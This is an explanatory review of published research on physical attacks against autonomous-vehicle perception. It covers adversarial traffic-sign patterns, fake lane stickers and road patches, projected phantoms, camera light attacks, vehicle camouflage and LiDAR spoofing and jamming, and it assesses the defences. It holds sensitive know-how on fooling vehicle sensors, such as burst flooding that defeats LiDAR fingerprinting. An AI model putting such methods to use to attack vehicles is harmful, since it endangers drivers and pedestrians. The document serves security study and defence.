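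C1 displays stop signs, C3 and C4 display speed limits, and C2 displays both, which gives five functions to attack. Testing each function with three methods and two public detectors to build the patterns on gave 30 combinations. The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, a car approached the altered sign three times from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, the limit on the roof. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would need it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

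In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed on all three runs. In the other two it succeeded on all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when attacks were transferred between models. Both successes were against C2's stop sign function, one with RP2 and one with SIB. C2 read every altered speed limit sign correctly. The original FTE paper had reported the highest success rate, 89.8%, and had also demonstrated the attack on an unnamed commercial car, but FTE failed against all four cars in these tests.

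The 6.67% is an average over combinations, not the chance that any particular car will miss a sign. Four of the five functions resisted every attack, and the fifth failed completely against two patterns not designed for it. RP2 had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in its original paper, so a poor result on research models doesn't guarantee that a commercial car is safe from the same attack.

Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional successes. An attack that worked on half of all approaches would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The 28 failures are good evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to these cars, but weaker evidence about any single combination. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the American cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That seems generous, because it counts every car sold by the five brands on their list,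 one of which they didn't test.

### One glimpse can be enough

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep responding to a sign after it is gone, which makes signs harder to hide. They parked a car, held up a sign beside the road ahead for one second, and took it away. After waiting up to 60 seconds, they drove past the empty spot. C2, C3 and C4 behaved as though the sign were still there. The stop sign stayed on C2's display until the car had passed the spot, and the speed limits appeared when the car passed it. The result was the same in every run.

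Wang and colleagues use the term "spatial memorization" for a design in which the car stores a sign's type and position and deletes them only after passing that position, however long that takes. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds. The design makes sense for normal driving, since a lorry may block the camera's view of a sign that still applies.

Remembering signs also changes how often an attack has to succeed. If a car approaching a sign gets ten chances to recognise it, a hiding attack has to succeed all ten times, because the car remembers the sign after recognising it once. For the same reason, an appearing attack has to succeed only once.

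If the ten chances are independent of one another, which is a simplification, the probabilities multiply. A pattern that hides the sign with probability 0.9 at each moment hides it for the whole approach with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A poster that passes for a sign with probability only 0.1 at each moment fails all ten times with the same probability, so it gets a false sign into memory with probability

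1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The second pattern is far weaker at each moment but almost twice as likely to mislead the car.

Earlier papers usually reported the share of video frames in which an attack worked as the car approached the sign. This average can be very misleading. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second half, so the average is 50%. But a hiding attack with these results fails every time, because the car stores the sign in the first half, while an appearing attack succeeds every time.

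They turn the argument into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They divide the distance d over which the car can normally detect the sign into n equal stretches, and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each stretch, f₁ to fₙ. If the car travels at speed v and needs at least time t to store a sign, each stretch contains k = d / (n × v × t) chances to store it. Then

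SysHA = f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁)ᵏ × (1 − f₂)ᵏ × … × (1 − fₙ)ᵏ

With five chances and a frame rate of 50% throughout, SysHA is about 3% and SysAA about 97%. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of the three hiding attacks in this way, using printed stop signs outdoors and the research models for which the inventors had designed each attack:

| Attack | Average share of frames hidden | Weakest stretch | SysHA |
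|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0%, at 5–10 m | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6%, at 5–10 m | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1%, at 15–20 m | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly from 20 to 30 metres away but mostly failed closer in, and one weak stretch of the approach is enough to spoil a hiding attack. On six other research models, the attacks' average success rate fell from 39.1% when measured by frames to 12.6% when measured by SysHA, which is much closer to the 6.67% on real cars. The SIB paper's appearing attack scored lower than its hiding attack when measured by frames but much higher by the new measure, at 64.2% against 12.4% on the same six models.

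### How far the arithmetic can be trusted

The percentages depend heavily on t, and the experiment showed only that one second was long enough. A shorter time might also have been enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. At 30 mph a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, which gives it roughly two chances to detect the sign if t is 1 second and 45 if t is 0.05 seconds. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on 79% of approaches in the first case and less than 1% in the second.

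Independence is also doubtful, since two frames taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, and a pattern that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack above would work 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%, matching the simple average. Real cars presumably fall between this case and full independence. Even so, under the same assumptions as the formulas, an appearing attack is never harder than a hiding attack with the same success rate in each stretch.

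The successes against C2 suggest that a pattern's success at one moment is far from independent of its success at the next. If C2 can read a stop sign from 30 metres, it had at least 13 seconds at 5 mph to recognise the sign, and one second is enough to store it. If the chances were independent, a pattern that succeeds 90% of the time at each of 13 moments would work for a whole approach about a quarter of the time, and for three approaches in a row less than 2% of the time. Two patterns worked for three in a row. Either they were almost perfect against this car, or their success at one moment made success at the next much more likely.

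Spatial memorization doesn't explain the differences between the four cars either. C1 resisted every attack without showing any sign of it, while C2 showed it and was the only car the attacks fooled. Wang and colleagues call it one potential major factor but don't settle on the others. They speculate that C2's maker may have tuned the stop sign function to avoid false alarms, or may use an older model.

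Because the test was run at low speed, the cars on the roof had about six times as long to recognise each sign as a car at 30 mph would have. By SysHA's logic, the extra time makes signs harder to hide, so some of the patterns that failed on the roof might work on a real street. Motion blur and vibration at higher speeds could make the patterns more or less effective.

### Posters that pass for signs

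If appearing attacks are easier, they should also transfer better to cars on sale, and a more recent study supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to design posters that look like advertisements or graffiti to people but that a detector identifies as a stop sign or a 5 km/h speed limit. An attacker needs no access to an existing sign and could put such a poster on a billboard or the back of a van.

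In outdoor tests with a camera set up like those of a commercial driving system, the posters fooled a research detector in 83.3% of frames on average. The false speed limit worked in more than 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The false stop sign's success rate fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that even the night-time rate would be enough for complete success on a car with spatial memorization, which needs to recognize a sign only once.

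They then tested the posters on the sign recognition systems of two leading car brands, where they succeeded 97% of the time across different sign types and positions. Hiding attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time. Spatial memorization would explain a gap like this, but the posters also come from a newer method that transfers better between research models, so the gap may not be due to memorization alone. In a simulated comparison, the older SIB posters fooled the model used to make them in 98.6% of cases, but six of the seven others in less than 7%. The new posters fooled seven of the eight models in more than three-quarters of cases. The two studies also share authors, so a test by another group would be valuable.

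Other work from late 2025 has tested only research models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) places its patches along the edges of signs. For its physical test, the researchers printed signs on A4 paper, much smaller than real ones, then photographed them and gave the photos to sign classifiers. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) uses near-infrared light, which many cameras record but people can't see, against models trained on German and American signs. Making the models read a stop sign as a speed limit was the hardest task, probably because the two signs look so different. That fits McAfee's finding that a little tape was enough to make one speed limit read as another.

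Wang and colleagues did not test misreading attacks, which memory affects in a less obvious way. As a car approaches an altered speed limit sign, it may read 35 from far away and 85 from nearby. The attack has to work at long range if the car keeps its first reading, but only over the last few metres if later readings replace earlier ones. Nobody outside the manufacturers seems to know which rule a given car follows.

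### From the display to the brakes

Wang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues counted a test as a success when a symbol was missing from a display or a false one appeared. Neither team showed a real car running a stop sign or braking for a poster on its own. Ma and colleagues' posters did cause unnecessary emergency stops in every run, but only in a simulator. Of the experiments on real cars described here, only McAfee's changed a car's speed, and it depended on an early cruise control feature that the driver had to switch on.

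SysHA counts a hiding attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign anywhere along the approach, including the last few metres. Recognition that late is enough to put a symbol on the display, but a car at 30 mph needs well over ten metres to stop even with hard braking, so it could not stop in time for a sign it first recognised from five metres away. RP2 hid the sign best at long range, so SysHA may understate the danger of such an attack for a car that brakes for signs.

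A person who notices that a stop sign is missing from the display can obey the real one. Beene gave this as a reason the threat was limited in 2020, when most self-driving cars still had safety drivers. It does not apply to robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, and none of these experiments tested one.

Driverless cars usually have another safeguard, a stored map. Mobileye told Bloomberg that autonomous vehicles would supplement sensing with maps built from data that many cars collect. The signs on the parking roof stood there only for the test, so no map could have contained them. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence in the websites or manuals of the brands they tested that the cars combine the camera with a map or other data, so their results are about cameras alone.

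A map should help most against attacks that hide permanent signs. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera finds none, the planner can stop the car anyway and lose only a few seconds. False signs are harder to reject because road crews put up temporary stop signs and speed limits that aren't on any map yet. A planner that ignored every unmapped sign would sometimes drive too fast past people at work.

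## Lane markings, projected images and lights

A car that stores the signs it detects needs to recognise a stop sign only once, but it has to locate its lane in every camera frame, and each result affects the steering. An attacker who wants to push the car out of its lane therefore has to sustain the error across frames. Projected images and lights pose a different problem because they can appear for a fraction of a second and leave no physical evidence.

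### From paint to steering angle

Lane centring is a driver-assistance function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, divide it into three steps. First, the software crops the front camera's image to the road ahead, uses a neural network to mark the points it classifies as lane lines, and fits a curve through the points on each side. Second, a controller takes the line midway between the two curves as the path and calculates a steering angle. Third, the car turns the steering towards that angle at a limited rate, which was at most 0.25 degrees per hundredth of a second in the system they tested.

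This limit makes a single bad frame almost harmless. Even if the network misplaces a line so badly that the controller outputs a steering angle of 90 degrees, the steering turns by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives. At 45 mph, that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres.

A sustained error grows very quickly, though. If the steering keeps turning the same way at a constant rate, the angle of the front wheels grows in proportion to time, the car's heading with the square of time, and its sideways offset with the cube:

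offset ≈ v² × r × t³ / (6 × L)

In the formula, v is the speed, r the rate at which the front wheels turn, t the time and L the distance between the axles. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with axles 2.7 metres apart and front wheels that turn one degree for every 15 degrees at the steering wheel. If it steers at the limit throughout, it is about 9 centimetres off course after half a second and 72 centimetres after a full second. The formula ignores tyre slip, and a real controller won't always steer at its limit, but a second or so of consistent error is clearly enough.

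The attacker's main difficulty is sustaining the steering error as the car moves. When the car drifts right, its camera moves with it, so the true lane lines appear further left in the image and the controller would normally steer back. A harmful pattern has to keep producing the error from each new position the car drifts into.

### Stickers at a junction

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the best-known test on a production car. Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested a Tesla Model S 75 running 2018 software.

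The lab first tried to make the car miss a real lane line. Strong digital noise on the camera image erased the line, but weaker noise left it almost unchanged. On a real road, patches stuck around the left line removed it from the car's display, but the lab thought a driver would notice even the smallest patches that worked. It suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

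The lab then tried to create a line. Drawing three small squares into a camera image made the network detect a lane line with high confidence, so the researchers stuck a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. The car, steering itself, took the stickers for a continuation of its right-hand line and followed them to the middle of the junction. There it mistook the left-hand line of the road ahead for its right-hand one and drove into the oncoming lane. As with signs, creating a false marking was easier than hiding a real one. Networks are trained to fill in the gaps in broken lines, which may well lead them to complete false lines too.

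Tencent Keen Security Lab doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many succeeded, so the test shows only that this could happen to one car with one software version. The researchers had broken into the car's computer to read the neural network's output while they designed their patterns, but the finished stickers don't require that access. An attacker could therefore hack their own car to design stickers meant to fool other people's cars.

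Tesla replied that the scenario was unrealistic and that drivers should take over if the car fails to recognise lanes, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. The lab suggested that a car should recognise when a lane leads against the traffic and ignore that lane.

### A patch that looks like a road repair

The Tesla test used a road with no lane lines of its own. Sato and colleagues wanted to know whether a car could also be led out of its lane on a properly marked road. They designed a printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair. It uses only shades of grey, stays darker than the lane paint, and leaves the real lane lines visible where it crosses them.

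The researchers computed the pattern using a model of the car's motion. For each candidate, the computer calculated how the car would steer, where that would put the camera next, and how the patch would look from there. It then adjusted the pattern to bend the detected lane lines as far as possible to one side.

The researchers targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to many ordinary cars by mounting a dashcam. They took 40 ten-second clips from recorded drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads. For each clip, they tried to steer the simulated car once to the left and once to the right, which made 80 scenarios. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's average reaction time. The least visible version of the patch succeeded in 97.5% of the scenarios, and two versions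 that were easier to see succeeded in all of them. The car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average.

These patches were large, at 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. In a comparison with simple white lines drawn over the same area, the success rate of both depended heavily on length:

| Length of altered road | Computed patch | Drawn white lines |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 14% |
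| 24 m | 91% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 54% |

The stickers in the Tesla test covered less than five metres, so they would probably have had little effect on a system like OpenPilot on a marked road. Still, *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats drawn lines as the more severe threat, since almost anyone can add them to a road.

The study tested parts of the process separately, without driving a car over a real patch. One test placed OpenPilot's own camera in front of a road and patch printed at one-twelfth scale. The software commanded 24.5 degrees of steering to the left with the patch, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without it. The effect held under 12 lighting levels, from dusk to an overcast midday. In a driving simulator, a 70-metre patch made the car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

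In the test with a real Toyota Camry, the researchers fed false lane lines directly into the software instead of using a patch. The car, driving at about 28 mph, hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs. In ten runs without the false lines, it touched none. The result shows how poorly the car's other safeguards worked. The lane departure warning did not go off because it relied on the same lane detector. Automatic emergency braking never triggered, and the collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

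These tests make the attack plausible against the version of OpenPilot that the researchers knew completely, but they are much weaker evidence about other cars. Even among three versions of OpenPilot's lane detector, a patch made for one version worked on another only 63% of the time on average. If the car does leave its lane, a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds may still avoid a crash on an empty road. But the driver would have little warning. When the researchers asked 100 people whether they would take over if they saw the patch ahead, fewer than a quarter said yes, even for the most visible version.

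The researchers tested five simple filters as defenses, including image compression and blurring. At any setting that left normal lane keeping intact, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A stored lane map could reveal the false curve, but the researchers knew of no driver-assistance system on sale that generally used one.

### Flat pictures that pass for objects

An image on a screen, unlike a road patch, doesn't have to stay in place until the car arrives. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested "phantoms", their term for flat images of people, vehicles or signs shown by a projector or on a screen. They ran the tests on a Tesla Model X, with two generations of Tesla's computer, and on a Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns the driver but doesn't steer or brake.

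Tesla's Autopilot braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, and it stopped the car in the middle of the road when a stop sign was inserted into an advertisement on a digital billboard. Unlike most of the sign experiments, these tests changed how a car sold to the public drove. The Mobileye system gave false notifications in response to both projected and displayed signs.

Nassi and colleagues say on their project page that showing a stop sign for 0.125 seconds, or three frames of an ordinary film, was enough to stop the Tesla. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, which summarises an article in Wired, gives 0.42 seconds for the Tesla and 0.125 seconds for the Mobileye. The difference affects whether a driver would notice the image, but both figures for the Tesla are under half a second. A car that stores a sign after detecting it once, briefly, would behave this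 way, although the experiment doesn't establish that the Tesla did so.

Nassi and colleagues attribute the reaction to how the models were trained, not to a programming error that would be easy to fix. The models had learned to recognise people and signs, but nobody had trained them to tell a real person from a picture of one. The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have detected nothing where the pedestrian was projected. The researchers believe Tesla chose to have the car brake on the camera's detections alone, as a precaution. Tesla's design is secret, so this is a guess, but it is a sensible one because radar can miss a real pedestrian. The other sensors would be of little use against a sign on a billboard, because the billboard is a solid object.

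Ordinary print can also fool a car. *bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that the Mobileye 630 PRO ignored a sign's colour and surroundings, and that it read a sign hidden in a printed advertisement as genuine. The paper also shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign, with no attacker involved.

### Checking whether an object is real

To catch phantoms with the camera alone, Nassi and colleagues trained four small neural networks, each of which examines one aspect of a detected object:

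- **Light:** whether the object's brightness fits a real object that reflects light.
- **Surface:** whether its texture looks right. Bricks may show through a face projected onto a wall.
- **Depth:** whether it has the depth of a real object.
- **Context:** whether it is in a believable place. A road sign rarely hangs in the middle of a tree.

The system then combines the four judgements. In the researchers' tests it caught 99.4% of phantoms and did not reject a single real object.

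The second figure matters more for safety, because a car that wrongly dismisses a real pedestrian as a projection may hit them, while a car fooled by a projection usually just brakes. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A system that correctly accepted all 3,000 real objects in a test could therefore still wrongly reject one in a thousand, which is far too many for a car that passes hundreds of people and signs a day. A manufacturer could reduce this danger by having the check lower the car's confidence in an object instead of deleting the object.

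More recent phantoms exploit the camera's position. An anamorphic image is a distorted drawing that looks right only from one viewpoint, like pavement art of a hole in the ground. *PHANTOM* (2025) placed such images on simulated roads, designed to look like an object only when the car was close. In sunny and cloudy weather, they fooled the detectors in every counted frame from 7 to 8 metres away. At 30 mph a car covers that distance in just over half a second, so it has almost no time to check a second view before it brakes or swerves. So far this result comes from a simulator, where the attacker knows exactly where the camera will be.

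### Light aimed at the camera

An attacker can also shine light into the camera lens. A strong beam may only dazzle the camera, but weaker light can be more misleading. Reflections between the glass elements of a lens produce faint copies of a bright source, like those in photographs taken towards the sun. *GhostImage* (2020) uses a projector to shape these copies into patterns that change a classifier's output.

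Most camera chips read an image row by row, so a laser that flickers very quickly brightens some rows and not others, leaving coloured stripes across the picture. The recogniser may get a traffic light's colour wrong or miss a sign if a stripe falls across it. Flicker can also cause problems without an attacker. Many LED traffic lights pulse too fast for people to see, and a camera with a very short exposure can capture one during its dark phase.

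The main practical limit is aiming the light at the camera lens. From 50 metres away, a lens 5 millimetres wide spans only about 0.006 degrees, and it bounces as the car moves. The attacker can widen the beam, but a beam a hundred times wider is ten thousand times less intense at the lens. The stripe or ghost must also land on the right part of the picture. *GhostImage* states that its patterns must overlap the target object almost completely, and assumes that the detector will crop the image to include them. For stripes, the attacker must also keep the flicker in step with the camera without being able to see the camera's timing.

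Images projected onto a road or wall are hard to see in daylight. A 3,000-lumen projector filling two square metres adds 1,500 lux. The picture would be almost invisible in direct sunlight, which supplies around 100,000 lux, but much brighter than its surroundings on a street lit to 10 lux at night. Digital billboards are bright enough to work by day, but an attacker has to buy the advertising space or break into the billboard's computer.

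Lights that aren't part of an attack can also confuse a camera. *bAdvertisement* includes a picture of a Tesla displaying the moon as a yellow traffic light, and *PaniCar* (2025) is about protecting driver-assistance cameras from emergency vehicle lights.

### A parked van that seems to pull out

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the change in viewing angle as a self-driving car passes a vehicle with a fixed pattern on its body. Most attackers instead try to make a pattern work from every angle. The pattern appears from a slightly different side in each frame, and the car's detector places the patterned vehicle a little further into the car's path each time. The tracking software treats these shifts as movement, the prediction software forecasts that the vehicle will cut in, and the planner brakes.

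The calculation looks for a pattern that maximises

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − λ × [(d₂ − d₁ − s)² + (d₃ − d₂ − s)²]

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the false sideways shifts in three successive frames, s is the desired increase from one frame to the next, and λ sets how much uneven movement counts against the pattern. A large but erratic error would look like noise, and the tracker might discard it. In one example the shifts were 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 metres, which resembles a vehicle steadily pulling out.

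Ju and colleagues tested the idea on 220 scenarios from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They report a success rate of up to 87.5%, where success means the planner brakes at 3 metres per second squared or more. That is firm braking, but only about a third as hard as a full emergency stop on a dry road.

The 87.5% represents seven successes in one group of eight scenes with vans. With so few scenes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to almost 100%. The researchers also tested the pattern on the same eight scenes they had used to compute it. When they tested patterns on other scenes, the best rate was 66.7%, and the averages for two sets of tracking and planning software were 55% and 62%. These lower figures are a better guide to what an attacker could expect on an unfamiliar street, provided the attacker knows the victim's detector. Patterns made for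 one detector shifted the vehicle by at most 0.13 metres when used on another, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 metres on the detector they were made for.

A test on recorded images also leaves out the car's response. If a real car began to brake, it would pass the van more slowly, the viewing angle would change less between frames, and the illusion might stop growing. Only a closed-loop test, in which the car's reaction changes what it sees next, could show whether it would brake briefly or come to a halt. The camouflage was added digitally, so the results don't include errors from printing a pattern or fitting it to a curved door. The tested detectors also didn't use LiDAR, which would measure the van's position directly. Ju and colleagues present a parked vehicle as the typical threat, but they sort their scenes by the other vehicle's direction of travel and give no separate result for parked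 vehicles.

In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) printed a camouflage pattern and stuck it to a full-size Audi to hide the car from detectors that combine images from several cameras into one view from above. They photographed the car with a six-camera rig from 150 combinations of angle and distance. Three detectors that had not been used to design the pattern failed to detect the camouflaged car in an average of 51% of the cases where they had detected it with normal paint.

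This pattern transferred far better than the false movement did, perhaps because making a detector miss a car takes less precision than making it shift the car by a chosen distance. But the researchers measured only detection, not whether a self-driving car would brake for the Audi. They also counted a detection as failed if the reported box overlapped the true one too little, and a planner that received such a box might still have avoided the car.

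## False and missing obstacles in distance sensors, and what combining sensors prevents

LiDAR and radar measure distance directly, unlike cameras, so a picture of a pedestrian on the road doesn't register as a person. But both rely on detecting the echo of their own signal, and they can mistake another signal for that echo.

### Distance from delay

A LiDAR's laser pulse travels to the object and back, so the distance is half of what light covers before the echo returns:

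distance = speed of light × delay / 2

If the echo returns after 100 nanoseconds, the distance is 300,000,000 × 0.0000001 / 2 = 15 metres. Each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance. The Velodyne VLP-16, a small LiDAR used in several of the experiments below, can detect echoes for about 667 nanoseconds after each pulse, long enough for one to return from 100 metres away.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that a LiDAR sensor of the basic design cannot distinguish a real echo from any other light that arrives while it is detecting light. Suppose the road is empty, and a pulse from a roadside laser reaches the sensor 33 nanoseconds after the sensor fires its own pulse. The LiDAR records a point 5 metres ahead, and if enough such points appear together, the car's perception software reports an obstacle.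 Now suppose a pedestrian is standing 15 metres away, and a stronger pulse drowns out the real echo. The pedestrian's point moves or vanishes, and if most of the pedestrian's other points also move or vanish, the software reports a clear road.

An attacker who sends back the LiDAR's own pulses can only create false points farther away than the attacker, because each pulse has to reach the attacker first. To create a closer point, the attacker has to send light before the LiDAR's pulse arrives, which requires predicting when the LiDAR will fire. Older models fire in a fixed sequence, which makes this prediction possible.

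Radar also measures distance from the delay of an echo, but it uses radio waves. Most car radars sweep their frequency continuously and work out the delay from the difference between the frequency they are sending and the frequency of the echo. A transmitter that imitates the sweep with a chosen lag can therefore create a false distance, and strong interference can hide a weak echo. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* mentions several published methods that transmit signals into a victim's radar. The experiments below concern LiDAR.

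### A false car made of 60 points

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues tried to make Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, detect a vehicle that wasn't there. Their laser could reliably place about 60 false points within a slice 8 degrees wide, while a real car nearby may return a thousand. They first added false points to recorded scans, at 100 different angles and then in 100 random patterns, but Apollo never reported an obstacle.

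They then used a computer to search for positions for the false points that would mislead Apollo's trained detector. The detector divides the surroundings into a grid seen from above and summarises each cell in eight numbers, such as the number of points and their greatest height. This discards much of the height information, so the detector can group false points with real reflections from the ground. In one case, it combined 20 false points with real ones into an obstacle of 283 points. With 60 false points, the attack created an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in about 75% of cases, and Apollo classified every one as a vehicle.

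The researchers recorded the false points indoors with a real VLP-16 and digitally added them to 300 scans from a drive in Sunnyvale, California. They knew the detector completely and did not have to aim at a moving car. In a simulator that replays recorded data, the false vehicle made Apollo brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second, and kept it waiting after a traffic light turned green. The simulator did not model physical limits on braking, so the braking figure shows only what the software planned. Stopping that fast would require a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can usually manage.

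*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) traces the weakness to detectors ignoring patterns of occlusion. A solid car blocks laser pulses, so it should leave a gap in the points behind it. A general attack exploiting this weakness succeeded about 80% of the time on average across the tested models, without knowledge of their internals. A check for physically impossible patterns reduced the success rate to 5.5%, and a redesigned network reduced it to about 2.3%. An attacker who knew about these defences might do better.

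### Making real obstacles disappear

Later attacks hid real obstacles from the sensor. Some time their pulses so that an object's points seem to lie far away, or so close to the sensor that the software discards them. *You Can't See Me* (2023), also led by Yulong Cao, demonstrated this kind of removal on a moving target, but only at up to 5 km/h and from 10 metres away, according to *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2025).

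Many newer LiDARs have two features that make such timing harder. Timing randomisation varies when each pulse leaves, so an attacker can't predict it. Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and the LiDAR accepts an echo only if its gap matches. Manufacturers introduced both to stop LiDARs on different cars from interfering with one another, and the protection against attackers is a side effect.

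Randomisation largely defeats attacks that place false obstacles precisely, but an attacker can still flood the sensor with so many pulses that the real echoes are lost. This technique, called high-frequency removal, requires no prediction. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes the newer sensors as having different vulnerabilities from older ones.

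Fingerprinting protects much better against flooding. In earlier work that Sato and colleagues cite, high-frequency removal succeeded against it only 2.1% of the time. But if the false pulses are dense enough, some pairs will match the fingerprint's gap by chance. Sending pulses that fast overheats the laser, so for the 2025 paper the researchers fired in short bursts, only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In static tests, this adaptive attack removed 96% of the points in the targeted area on one LiDAR with fingerprinting and 100% on another, compared with at most about 20% for ordinary flooding. Outdoors, it made Apollo's detector miss a real car 12 metres away 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

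A longer or more complicated fingerprint would be harder to match but would also need more laser power. Eye safety limits that power, and any power used for the fingerprint can't be used to detect distant objects.

### Tests at 60 km/h

To test whether removal works at realistic speeds, Sato and colleagues built roadside equipment that finds a LiDAR by the infrared light it emits and tracks it from up to 110 metres away. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof along a private road at 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The laser was meant to hide a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane.

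They tried ordinary flooding on a Livox Horizon, a newer LiDAR, and the adaptive version on a Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, with the no-attack figures converted from detection rates:

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
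| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Horizon result is strong because the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was about 20 metres away, and the car's speed made little difference. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time.

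The AT128 result is less clear. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without the attack, so the 50% "success" there isn't evidence that the laser worked. The attack clearly worked beyond 40 metres, but at 30 to 40 metres the detector still found the pedestrian in 13% of frames. This matters because a hiding attack has to keep working, as with traffic signs. At 60 km/h a car covers those 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, which allows six scans at a typical ten per second. If the scans were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all six would be 0.87⁶, or about 43%.

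The researchers also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that used an older LiDAR and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car the size of an SUV, but under attack it drove into the car at about 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. Few studies in this field have managed closed-loop tests like these on a physical vehicle. But the vehicle was slow, and the researchers did not test the attack that caused the crash on a car driving itself at 60 km/h.

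The equipment aims only from side to side, so it needs a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height. The parts cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and laptop cost about another $11,000. Nobody in these experiments attacked a commercial robotaxi. The researchers warned companies that use LiDAR before publishing, and acknowledge that a company such as Waymo may have its own defences.

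Flooding produces an obvious pattern of random points that software should be able to recognise. Sato and colleagues recommend that a car check for it and respond safely, for instance by slowing down. This would prevent many collisions, but an attacker who only wants to hold up traffic would still succeed.

### Protections inside the sensor

Recent work tries to reject false light before the sensor records it as a point. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* describes a chip that picks random parameters for every laser shot, aiming to use only echoes of the LiDAR's own laser. Its designers assume that an attacker may know how the defence works but can't predict those parameters. This is sensible because a defence that relies on keeping its workings secret fails once someone takes the sensor apart.

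*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* proposes a way to recover the scene from the full light signal that the sensor received. Software that gets only the points computed from that signal has little information for telling false points from real ones, because they look statistically the same.

Randomised timing may also help protect a vehicle's estimate of its own position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that uses false points to corrupt this estimate. The attacker must know the LiDAR's scan pattern, so the attack may be less effective against sensors with random timing or fingerprints. However, checks on laser pulses may not stop every kind of attack. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated electromagnetic interference as a way to alter a LiDAR's output without using laser light.

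### Mirrors, spray and steam

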